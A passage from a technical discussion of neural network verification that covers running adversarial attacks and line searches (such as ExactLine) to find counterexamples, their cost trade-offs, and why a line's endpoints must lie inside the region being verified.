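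Verifiers already use such attacks to search for violations, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls this common. The program in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) starts with a short PGD attack. It runs a larger search, from 128 starting points in parallel on a GPU, only if that attack fails.

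A line search could instead use the direction an attack suggests. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched for the boundary along the gradient direction at each image. The distance to the boundary along this line was on average only 1.06 times the shortest distance they found by optimisation. For 7% of the images, though, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. They also ran an attack that minimised the training loss for the wrong class within a distance of 0.5. For one image whose boundary was 0.178 away, the attack returned an altered image at a distance of 0.494, although the line to that image crossed the boundary much earlier.

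ExactLine would find every crossing on such a line. It makes sense to run the attack first, because a ten-step attack needs only ten gradients and the line to an altered image can have hundreds of pieces. The line search would then run only on the cases where the attack failed. If it takes 6 seconds and the complete verifier takes 600, it saves time on average only if it finds a counterexample in more than 1% of those cases. Nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

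### Which endpoints make the result matter

How much a violation on a line matters depends on the input where it occurs. A strange label on a blend of two photographs may have no practical consequences. Swaminathan and Akgün similarly note that points on their surfaces need not look like natural images. A path through an image generator avoids some of this problem, but the result then depends on the generator.

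The violation may also lie outside the region we care about. Suppose we want to know whether a photograph keeps its label when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, and the second photograph differs from it by 0.8 in at least one pixel. The line leaves the box of allowed changes at or before α = 0.125, so a change of label at α = 0.5 doesn't show that the label changes inside the box. To search the box, we should choose both endpoints inside it, for example the photograph and the result of an attack.

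Even the lines that describe real situations do so only approximately, because aircraft don't fly at exactly the speeds we fixed and incomes don't rise perfectly steadily. If the sensors can be wrong by up to e, measured in the same units as the distance in L, the proof covers the real situation only if m/L is greater than e.
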